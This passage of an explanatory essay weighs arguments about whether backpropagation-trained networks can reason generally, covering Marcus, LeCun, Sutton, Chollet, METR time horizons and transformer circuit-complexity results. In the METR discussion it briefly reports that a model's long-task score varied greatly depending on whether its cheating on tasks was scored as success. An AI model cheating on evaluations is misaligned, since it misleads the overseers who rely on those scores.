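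This happens because of how backpropagation changes weights. The gradient for a weight is the error signal at its receiving end multiplied by the activity at its sending end. The last input digit was 0 in every example, so the gradient for every weight leading out of that input was zero, and those weights stayed at their random starting values. The last output unit should always have been off, so its errors could train it to stay off but not when to switch on. The other three output units were learning to copy, but that didn't help the last one, because the weights into each output unit change only in response to that unit's own error. The output units share hidden units, but each still has to learn its own connections to them. Marcus calls this training independence.

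He does not regard the network's answer as a mathematical mistake. The last digit was never 1 in the training examples, so predicting that it never will be is a legitimate induction, though people make a different one.

More training on the last digit does not necessarily help. Marcus built a second network with a switch between copying a number and inverting it, which meant turning each 0 into 1 and each 1 into 0. He trained it to invert all 16 four-digit inputs but to copy only the even ones, and it still could not copy 1111. He found the same failure in a network that predicted the next word. After training on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", it could not complete "a blicket is a", even if "blicket" had appeared in other sentences.

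People seem to learn to apply patterns to new items very early. Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-old babies two minutes of syllables that all followed one pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". The babies then looked longer when new syllables broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than when they followed it ("wo fe wo"). Marcus does not claim that all human learning generalizes this well. In one study he cites, people who adjusted to distorted feedback while pointing at one or two places on a screen adjusted much less when pointing elsewhere.

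Marcus describes a network that avoids this problem, and it is almost the same as the one-weight network from the start of this subject. A single unit holds the whole number and the output is w × x, so training the network to copy 2 and 4 pushes w to 1, and it then copies 7 correctly. Backpropagation trains both this network and the one that fails, so it can't cause the failure alone. The failure comes from combining backpropagation with a design that gives each digit separate weights.

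Reusing weights is another way to avoid this problem. A network that applied the same weights to all four digits would learn to copy the last one from training on the other three. Convolutional networks reuse weights across an image, and transformers reuse them at every position in a text. Language models also split unfamiliar words into familiar pieces, so "blicket" doesn't need a unit that was never trained. Marcus's result therefore doesn't apply directly to current language models, although it would take further experiments on recombination to show how general their rules are. He could fairly answer that reusing weights builds in the assumption that all positions work alike, though this is far less structure than a system of symbols and rules.

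### What Marcus proposes, and what he predicted

In the same chapter, Marcus lists what a system needs to generalise freely. It must keep variables separate from their values, represent relations between variables, attach any value to a variable, apply operations to variables whatever their values, and extract such relations from examples. Ordinary computer code does everything but the last, while neural networks are good at learning from examples. Marcus proposes combining the two, an approach now called neurosymbolic AI. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he says that networks learn well but generalise weakly, and that symbolic systems generalise well but learn weakly.

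In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus applied the argument to the image and game-playing systems of the day. He raised ten concerns and concluded that other techniques must supplement deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) if AI is to become general. He argued that networks interpolated well between known examples but did not extrapolate well beyond them. A person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can say at once whether a friend has one, while networks needed thousands of examples or more to learn a concept. Marcus also cited other researchers' tests. In one, a system that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when the researchers changed the height of the paddle. In another, the average accuracy of 16 question-answering systems fell from 75% to 36% when the researchers added irrelevant sentences to the passages.

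Gary Marcus's 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, extended his criticism to language models and to scaling. He argued that the scaling laws were observations that might not hold forever, and that larger models were already falling short on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. His main example was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by a score of three to one.

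By 2026, Marcus saw commercial AI products as evidence for his view. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he gave that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because it surrounds a language model with conventional software. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, which he described as classical symbolic AI. In May, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code in the product. Two weeks later, Marcus (2026) called the industry's turn to harnesses and tools "absolute vindication".

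Some critics think Marcus has quietly weakened his position. In a forum thread posted by NotInOurNames, one commenter accused him of moving from "LLMs are the wrong approach" to the much milder claim that LLMs need a code interpreter. Marcus replies that he said explicitly in 2018 and 2022 that deep learning would need supplementing, and both texts confirm this.

His more specific claims have had mixed results. The even-number result still holds for the networks he described. The Breakout and question-answering failures were real, but they were failures of particular systems. His suggestion that scaling was ceasing to improve reasoning looks wrong now that models have gone from unreliable addition to a Millennium Prize problem, though reinforcement learning and tools contributed as well as size. He also proposed a good test in 2014, which he described again to Hoffmann in *Not on the Best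 Path*. An AI should be able to watch a new film and explain the characters' motives, the jokes and the irony as reliably as an average viewer.

The central claim, that general AI needs symbolic components, is much harder to test. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call the neurosymbolic approach the most promising path to robust reasoning, but they also call it a "broad church". If any conventional code around a network counts as a symbolic component, practically every AI product already has one.

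### What tool use proves

Marcus's opponents resisted adding symbols. Scientific American quotes Sutton calling it "probably a mistake", and reports that LeCun called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how networks learn. Does the success of models that write code and call proof checkers show that Sutton and LeCun were wrong?

If developers get better results by giving a network tools such as a programming language or a proof checker, there is a good case that the network was missing something that symbols provide. A programming language has the general rule for copying that the even-number network lacked. The instruction y = x copies 1111 even if the computer has never handled a number ending in 1. A proof checker rejects every invalid step, whereas training can only make a network less likely to produce one.

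The reply is that a trained network determines what to write and when to call the tool. Interpreters have existed for decades without solving unfamiliar problems, and they run a program whether or not it is correct. Before the interpreter can do anything, the model has to identify which quantities matter and how they are related, using weights set by gradient descent. Another commenter in the same forum thread argued that the tool isn't part of the machine that learns, and that people don't become symbolic by using Python.

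The reply seems right about built-in symbols. Marcus's original argument was about what happens inside the learner. A baby who notices a pattern of syllables can't call a code interpreter, and neither can someone completing "a blicket is a". Tool use supports his practical, then-unfashionable advice to combine networks with conventional software. It gives much less support to the idea that designers must build variables and rules into the network.

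It doesn't prove the opposite either. A model might write a correct program by adapting similar ones from its training data, then fixing the errors the interpreter reports until something works. It would help to compare the same model with and without its tools, and to compare it with a weaker model in the same harness. Marcus writes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling, but he offers no such comparison.

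Fodor and Pylyshyn never objected to networks that implement a symbol system. If training alone produced such a network, their theory of thought could still be right, and engineers would not need to build the symbols in.

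## The view that the training, not backpropagation, is the limit

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and François Chollet, all prominent critics of language models, object to what the models learn from and to what developers count as success. They expect machines to learn most of what they need, without people building symbols into a network by hand, and they would keep backpropagation for much of the work.

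### LeCun on text and the physical world

LeCun, who built the convolutional network in the late 1980s, left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 to found AMI Labs. At a Paris conference in July, he argued that language models handle sequences of symbols well enough to pass exams, but that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

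LeCun has often quantified the comparison. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, which adds up to about 115 trillion bytes over that time. The main training run of the largest K2 model used 15.1 trillion tokens, or about 60 trillion bytes at four bytes each. So the child has taken in roughly twice as much raw data through the eyes alone as the model did in that run.

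Bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use, though, because each moment of vision is nearly the same as the last. LeCun counts this repetition as an advantage, since a learner can only find regularities in data that has some. People born blind also become general reasoners, which is harder for him to explain. He can answer that they still learn from touch, sound and movement, but that would mean contact with the world matters much more than the number of bytes.

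LeCun thinks text fails to provide a world model, an internal representation from which a system can predict what will happen next. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model produced sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, apparently because it had no usable map of the city. The experiment tested one model trained on very narrow data, so it is weak evidence about models trained on much more. The article also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's warning that "world model" has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody knows how much such a model would need to contain.

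### Predicting what matters and ignoring the rest

LeCun set out his alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A network that learns from video by predicting the next frame pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts tokens, has to guess details that nobody can know, such as where each splinter of a falling glass will land. If a pixel is equally likely to turn out black (0) or white (1), the guess with the lowest average squared error is 0.5, a grey that never occurs, so a picture made of such guesses is blurry.

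His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the next frames instead:

1. An encoder network turns the present frames into a list of numbers, their representation.
2. A second encoder, usually a near copy, does the same for the frames that came next.
3. A predictor network takes the present representation, along with any action the system took, and guesses the later one.
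4. The loss is the distance between the guess and the later representation, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Because the target is a representation, the encoder can leave out the splinters and keep the fact that the glass broke. But it can also output the same numbers for every scene, which makes prediction perfect and useless. Designers prevent this by adding a penalty when representations don't vary, or by letting the second encoder change only slowly.

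To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, imagines many possible sequences of actions, and uses the predictor to work out where each would lead. It takes the first action of the sequence that ends nearest the goal, observes the result, and plans again. Meta tried this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which it had trained on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories picked up and placed new objects with success rates of 65% to 80%.

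This design keeps almost all of gradient training. LeCun would give up predicting raw data, relying on text, and much of reinforcement learning, so the limit he describes lies in the data and the architecture.

AMI Labs has yet to show that the approach leads to general reasoning. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion, and that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May offered a proof supporting JEPA's training target but found current models brittle. In July, AMI's Pascale Fung argued that JEPA has a structural advantage over world models that generate raw data (Leiphone, *AMI Labs 冯雁*). By September the company was still in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, though it had worked with partners to explore manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping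 a lot of secrets*, 2026). In October, Constantin's *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026) described AMI as building world models for industry.

### Do small errors ruin long chains?

LeCun also has an older argument, which would count against language models even if they had better data. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before. Suppose that at every step there is a chance e of straying from the set of acceptable answers, and that the model never gets back. The chance that n steps in a row are right is then

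(1 − e)^n

If errors are independent and each step has an error rate of e = 0.01, the chance of getting every step right is about 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. Improving the model only delays this decline. At e = 0.001, the chance falls to 37% after 1,000 steps instead of 100.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are never corrected. A model can reread its work and fix mistakes, and a test that runs the work can also catch them. Suppose a checker examines each block of ten steps and rejects 99% of faulty blocks and no correct ones, and the model redoes each rejected block until it passes.

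| Steps | All correct, no repair | All correct, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90.0% |

The checks add only about 10% more attempts, because most blocks are right the first time. The chance of success still falls with length, but about ninety times more slowly. This calculation generously assumes that a second attempt is as likely to be right as the first. A model that misunderstands the task will probably make the same mistake again.

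We can look up whether real models behave more like the middle column or the right-hand one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be before models fail at it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. METR times human experts on each task, fits a curve to a model's success rate against those times, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, however quickly the model works.

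Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year. To fit this trend into LeCun's formula, the rate of unrepaired errors would also have to fall tenfold every year. The formula allows that, but if errors fall that fast, it doesn't set a fixed limit on the length of tasks models can finish.

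An older METR result raises a different problem for the formula. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If random slips had made every attempt a coin toss, all six results would have agreed on only about one task in 32. GPT-5's failures seem to have depended more on its lacking something that particular tasks required than on the length of the chain.

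The time horizon estimates are rough. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so progress through that range was easier than a later increase by the same factor. METR (2026) warned that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated some of the model's behaviour. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

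### Half a million lines in 11 days

One large project shows how repairing errors works in practice. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Even with only one mistake per 10,000 lines, the chance of translating them all correctly would be less than one in 10²³ by LeCun's formula.

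Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Claude produced about 1,300 lines of the translation a minute at its peak, but that none of the code worked yet. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, and they kept undoing one another's changes until Sumner had the instructions rewritten. Two other copies reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. They once found code that would free the same memory twice, which Rust's compiler had accepted. Claude then worked through the compiler's error messages and, after that, Bun's test suite, which makes about a million checks.

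The whole job took 11 days, and Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year. Willison (2026) found signs that the Rust version was running on millions of devices by July. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but anyone can inspect the program.

The conditions were about as favourable as one could find, because the old program specified exactly what the new one should do, the tests already existed, and Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems and correcting the process. The case disproves the claim that a model must drift into nonsense over a long job, but it is little evidence about work for which nobody has a test.

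The latest results are much weaker on that kind of work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. LeCun's worry therefore still applies in a narrower form, since errors can still accumulate where neither the model nor anything around it can detect them.

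### Sutton on learning from experience

Sutton would say that a language model can't tell whether an answer is right because it has nothing to check it against. In a 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he argued that imitating people's words is not a way of understanding the world. In his view, a real learner predicts what will happen, sees what does happen, and changes when the two differ, while a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation. He also said that predicting the next token isn't a goal, because it changes nothing in the world, and that without a goal no answer is better than another.

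The learner Sutton has in mind repeatedly senses, acts and receives a reward throughout its life. It has a policy for choosing actions, a sense of its present state, a model of what its actions lead to, and a "value function" that estimates how well things are going. The value function lets it learn before the final result is known. Suppose a chess player estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then takes a piece and raises the estimate to 65%. The rise of 15 points immediately reinforces the move, though the game may last another hour. He thinks the same method would work for a goal that takes ten years, such as building a company.

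Sutton cited animals as evidence, saying that nobody shows a baby which muscles to twitch and that squirrels learn a great deal without going to school. Patel objected that people learn difficult skills, like hunting seals in the Arctic, by copying their elders, since nobody could work out every step alone. Sutton agreed, but called copying a small addition to trial and error. That seems to dismiss copying too quickly when the question is about general reasoning, because squirrels are not general reasoners, and what people learn from one another may be a large part of the difference between squirrels and people.

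Patel's main reply was that developers already combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Imitating text gives a model reasonable first attempts, and reinforcement learning then rewards the ones that succeed. He argued that a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that mathematics can supply a goal, but thought it a special case because its rules already determine what each step leads to, whereas a learner in the physical world has to find that out.

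Training has moved somewhat closer to his view on this point. A model that practises operating a computer learns from the consequences of its own clicks, which nobody wrote down in advance. But engineers still choose the tasks and the rewards, and the learning usually stops when the model is released.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed says that they accept training a model before release but object to preventing it from learning afterwards. Their reason, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is so much more complex than any mind that no training can prepare a system for the particular customers, machines and colleagues it will meet. They also reject synthetic data, because a program can only generate a world much simpler than the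 real one.

One answer is that the model's weights may not need to change. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, on LessWrong, includes the suggestion that a whole system could learn continually, perhaps by keeping notes and looking things up. Sutton is unimpressed, because forming new concepts required adjusting the weights a vast amount the first time. Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the context, but thinks the weights must change too.

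If weights keep changing, new lessons tend to overwrite old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable". He would have the network learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. He would also use "continual backprop", which is ordinary backpropagation that also regularly adds units with random weights. Standard training randomizes weights only at the start, and Sutton says that this initial variety gets used up. He and Javed hope to combine the two techniques over the next couple of years.

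Sutton therefore keeps backpropagation but doubts that it is enough. He told Patel that "gradient descent will not make you generalize well". It finds a solution to the training problems, and if several solutions fit, nothing in the method favours the one that works elsewhere. Marcus's network that copied only even numbers is an example. However, there is some reason to think that networks tend to learn simple functions, which often generalise. When networks generalise well, Sutton credits the researchers, who tinker until they find a design that works. He may be right about that, but a general reasoner produced by such tinkering would still be a network trained by backpropagation.

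### Chollet on skill and intelligence

Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning software Keras, thinks people are wrong to infer intelligence from impressive performances. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a developer can achieve almost any level of skill at a fixed task by programming in the answers or supplying unlimited practice. A chess program that beats every human may be unable to learn draughts. He instead defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking account of what the learner already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the test differs from the training.

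Without its weightings for the value of each task and the likelihood of each course of training, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of GD / (P + E)

Each quantity is a share of the information in a solution to the task, measured by the length of the shortest program for that solution. P, for priors, is the share the learner had at the start. E is the share it received from experience. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share missing from the shortest program that handles only the training cases.

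Suppose two learners start with the same priors, P = 0.1, and reach the same skill on a task with GD = 0.6. The one that needed experience of 0.2 scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, and the one that needed 0.5 scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. If the training cases reveal the whole solution, GD is zero and so is the score, however well the system performs. No general method can calculate the length of the shortest program, so the formula serves mainly as a guide to designing tests, such as the ARC puzzles that Chollet published with it.

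Under this definition, when a language model picks up a new task from three examples, Chollet would count both the examples and whatever the model had already learned about that task from its trillions of training tokens. If we counted only the examples, the model would look like a very efficient learner. Chollet likewise counts what evolution gave people as priors.

To fix this, he proposes combining networks with program search. A short program can state a rule exactly, and often only a few examples are needed to identify it. The pairs 2 → 6 and 5 → 15, for instance, suggest "multiply by 3". Gradient descent is badly suited to finding programs directly because programs change in jumps. No small step leads from "add" to "multiply", so there is no slope to follow. Searching through every program works but soon becomes impractical, because with 100 possible instructions there are a trillion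 programs of six instructions.

Chollet would keep gradient training to narrow this search. A network can learn from experience which instructions look promising, much as a chess player sees at a glance which moves deserve thought. If it narrows the choice to five instructions at each of six steps, only 5⁶ = 15,625 programs remain, and a computer can test them all against the examples in moments. Like Marcus, Chollet wants exact rules, but he wants the system to discover them, whereas designers write the rules of a traditional symbolic program.

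Language models already do something similar when they write a program, run it and revise it. Chollet guessed in 2024 that OpenAI's o3 model searched among chains of thought, which he likened to programs in ordinary language. If he was right, reinforcement learning produced a version of his proposal inside a network, and his approach and the industry's differ less than they did in 2019.

His measure of efficiency also differs from a test of whether a machine can reason about unfamiliar problems. A system that needed a library's worth of text to learn to do this would still be able to do it. Efficiency matters most after that training, because a system that needs thousands of examples of each new kind of problem will fail whenever only three exist.

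## What problems a network can compute at all

A network can't learn a function that no setting of its weights would compute, however it is trained. A single-layer network can't compute XOR, for example. Modern networks have no limit as simple as that, but they may have others, depending on their design, the length of the problem, and whether they can write down intermediate steps before answering.

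### Universal approximation

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. His network computes

G(x) = Σ αⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Here x is the list of inputs, hidden unit j has weights wⱼ and constant bⱼ, and αⱼ is the weight on its connection to the output. The function σ is continuous, and approaches 0 for very negative totals and 1 for very positive ones. For any continuous function of inputs between 0 and 1, and any margin of error above zero, some network of this form stays within that margin of the function over the whole range. Other mathematicians reached similar results at about the same time, and Hornik (1991) showed that the result holds for any continuous, bounded, nonconstant σ.

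The reason this works is easy to see with one input. A unit with a very large weight switches almost instantly from 0 to 1 at some point. Subtracting a second unit that switches slightly later leaves a bump, which is 1 between the two points and 0 elsewhere. Bumps of different heights, placed side by side, can approximate any curve like the bars of a bar chart, and narrower bumps approximate it more closely. Cybenko's own proof is less helpful to an engineer. It assumes that networks cannot approximate some function and derives a contradiction, which shows that good weights exist but not what they are or whether gradient descent would find them.

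The theorem also puts no limit on the number of units. Ten bars along each input means ten bars in total for one input, but 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred inputs. Many functions need far fewer units, but the theorem does not guarantee this. It guarantees nothing outside the bounded range either. Because σ levels off in both directions, a network that closely matches f(x) = x between 0 and 1 must eventually flatten out, while the function keeps rising.

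The theorem's most important limitation for reasoning is that it fixes the number of inputs. We want one network, with one set of weights, to follow a list of ten instructions or ten thousand. Theorists therefore study how the amount of computation a problem requires grows with the length of its input.

### Circuit depth and TC0

Researchers compare networks with circuits of simple logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth is the number of rounds a calculation takes, however many gates work in each round.

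Some calculations that look long can be done by a shallow circuit. Suppose a light switch starts off, and each 1 in a string flips it. Its final position depends only on whether the number of ones is odd, so we don't have to follow the flips one at a time. For the string 1011, one round of gates can check whether there are at least one, two, three and four ones. (Majority gates with some constant inputs can do this.) The answers are yes, yes, yes and no. A second round finds that the count is exactly three, because it is at least three and not at least four. In the third round, a single gate outputs 1 if the count is exactly one or exactly three. A longer string needs more gates, but still only three rounds.

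TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC0. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average over other positions and passes the result through a small network. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can do both steps, so a circuit of fixed depth can also carry out a fixed number of layers.

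The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows as the logarithm of the input length. That is roughly enough to write down a position in the text, which takes 10 bits for 1,000 tokens and 20 bits for a million. Real models use fixed precision, which is more restrictive. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that fixed precision reduces the class to AC0, which has no majority gates and so can't decide whether most of a long string's bits are ones. The limit comes from rounding, which *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a tiny number format in which 9 rounds to 8, so a count that has reached 8 never grows by adding ones. The same paper found that transformers with fixed precision and no information about word order are weaker still. If such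 a transformer never stops writing, it eventually repeats the same tokens in a loop.

It is harder to name a particular problem that a transformer can't solve in one pass. According to Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC0. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) still listed the equality of the two classes as an open question in August. When theorists say that a transformer can't solve systems of linear equations in one pass, they mean that it can't unless TC0 equals P, which few expect but nobody has ruled out.

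In 2024, Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit that doesn't rely on any such conjecture. It concerns problems that chain several functions together, and it applies only to extremely long inputs. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that the limit would apply to three ordinary open models only if the prompt had more than 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens.

### Five cups and a long list of moves

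The standard example of a problem that seems to need depth is tracking five cups as someone shuffles them. Here is a short list of moves, with the cups labelled A to E.

| Move | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| swap positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| swap positions 4 and 2 | C D E B A |

Counting was enough for the light switch, but here the order of the swaps matters. Starting from A B C, swapping the first two cups and then the last two gives B C A. Doing the same swaps in reverse order gives C A B. A circuit that only counted how often each swap occurred would give the same answer for both.

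This alone doesn't prove that the problem needs depth, since there might be a shortcut. But David Barrington proved in 1989 that shuffles of five objects can encode every problem in a class called NC1, such as working out whether a long formula of ANDs and ORs is true. If a fixed-depth circuit with majority gates could follow five cups through lists of any length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most theorists believe they are different, which is a reason to doubt that a shortcut exists. The argument doesn't apply to four cups, because shuffles of four objects break down into stages that a circuit can handle by counting.

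More layers help, though. A network can combine moves 1 and 2 into one rearrangement, moves 3 and 4 into another, and so on, all in parallel, then keep combining the results in pairs until one is left. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this method for parity, where n items take log₂ n layers. Ten rounds cover about 1,000 moves, and 20 rounds cover about a million. The largest K2 model has 61 layers, which is deep enough for a million moves even if each round takes three layers. The theory makes it very likely that any fixed number of layers fails on sufficiently long lists, but it doesn't rule out success on lists that anyone would give a model in practice.

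A model does not need extra layers if it writes down the order after each move. It writes the order after the first move, reads it back, applies the second move, and continues. Each step depends only on the latest order and the next move, so the same few layers can do every step. The last order it writes is the answer.

A different architecture, the recurrent network, also works. It reads its input one item at a time and updates an internal state, much as a person would watch the cups. Merrill and colleagues trained one on shuffles of five objects, and it learned them with a single layer. Transformers with a fixed number of layers could not, and neither could the popular state-space models, which designers had hoped would keep track of a changing situation. Training the recurrent network also relied on backpropagation, so the limit here comes from the architecture. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest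 that transformers have this limit because they process all their tokens in parallel, which also makes them quick to train. They expect similar limits in any design that is equally parallel.

Astra reportedly reuses layers, but the theorem still applies if the number of repeats is fixed. Fixed repetition only makes the network somewhat deeper. For the theorem not to apply, the number of repeats would have to grow with the size of the problem.

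### How much written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that transformers can solve more problems with a longer chain of thought. The table combines their results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
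| about log n | only problems in L (logarithmic space) |
| about n | five cups, and any other task with a fixed set of possible states |
| up to some power of n | exactly the problems in P |
| no limit | anything a Turing machine can compute |

A program that runs in logarithmic space has just enough memory to keep a few pointers into its input. A logarithmic number of steps is only about 20 for an input of a million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a reasoning problem that so few steps would help with. Kolaitis and Sengupta give a tighter limit, under which a transformer with that many steps can still solve only problems in TC0.

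A transformer whose number of steps grows as a power of n can solve every problem in P and no others. P includes solving linear equations and finding a route through a road network. It probably excludes problems such as satisfiability, which asks whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. All known methods for satisfiability can take exponentially long on the hardest formulas, on any computer.

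A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, and it can run any program. A transformer can't erase what it has written, so to imitate one it keeps a log of every symbol written and every movement along the tape. To find out what the current cell contains, it:

1. adds up all the movements so far, to work out where on the tape it is;
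2. finds the most recent step at which it was in the same place;
3. reads the symbol it wrote then.

The exact result for P relies on several idealisations. Attention determines how much each position in a transformer draws on the others. The proof assumes that each attention head averages equally over the positions it selects and ignores the rest, whereas real models spread attention unevenly over many positions. It also assumes that a position can look only at earlier positions and not at itself, that the network can rescale selected parts of its internal numbers, and that precision grows with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and chain. Other proofs assume less. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 result that transformers with ordinary attention and logarithmic precision have the full power of a Turing machine. Li and colleagues proved that even with fixed precision, a transformer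 can simulate any circuit with T gates in T written steps.

These theorems describe what some setting of the weights could do with unlimited room to write. Real models have a maximum text length, just as real computers have limited memory. Running a large model for a number of steps that grows as, say, the cube of the input length would also take far too much computation to be practical.

### When trained networks run out of depth

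Several experiments in 2026 tested how much a network can do in one pass. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to follow shuffles of five objects. They used only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess is right 1.7% of the time. Without a chain of thought, two-layer networks could follow about 8 moves, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. Training showed the networks the correct result after every move, so a lack of feedback does not explain these limits.

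Networks that wrote down the result after every move were always right on lists of up to 128 moves. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced these written results, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Networks that learned to write down only some of the results did no better than chance. Limited depth can't fully explain this last failure, because a four-layer network can combine several moves in one pass.

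The erasure result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a network that has learned to read its answer off the chain will fail without it, whether or not the problem requires one. He and colleagues found that erasing the chain reduced networks to chance accuracy even at adding numbers on a 60-hour clock, which a shallow circuit can do. Networks that never had a chain are a fairer test. On lists of 128 items, they could still do the clock arithmetic but not the shuffles, as the theory predicts.

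A model that is allowed to write out steps may still get them wrong. The researchers also gave the shuffles to Qwen3-32B, an open language model from 2025, as a puzzle about rotating an object. With its full chain of thought, it solved 62% of problems with four moves, 29% with eight, and at most 7.5% with more. Without a chain, it scored 3% or less. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) add in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that learning to write correct steps on short problems does not guarantee correct steps on longer ones, though that is a question about training.

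Kurtulush looked for the same pattern in ordinary test questions, with three open models and hypotheses registered before most of the data came in. The models answered either with almost no room to write or with up to 2,048 tokens. These are the results of Qwen-2.5-32B, the largest of the three, on arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren:

| Calculations needed | Answering at once | With written steps |
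|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Writing out steps raised the three models' scores by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics questions, but by less than 5 points on two sets of mostly factual questions. It still helped on the word problems when the names and numbers changed, so the models were not simply remembering answers.

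The hardest group contained only 14 problems, and problems with more calculations may be harder in other ways. Written steps also give a model more total computation, and the experiment could not separate the effect of that from the benefit of working in sequence. No theorem explains why a network with 64 layers should struggle with seven sums. These models failed far below the theoretical limits of their depth, so most of the shortfall probably comes from how they learned to use their layers during training.

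### Limits on every computer

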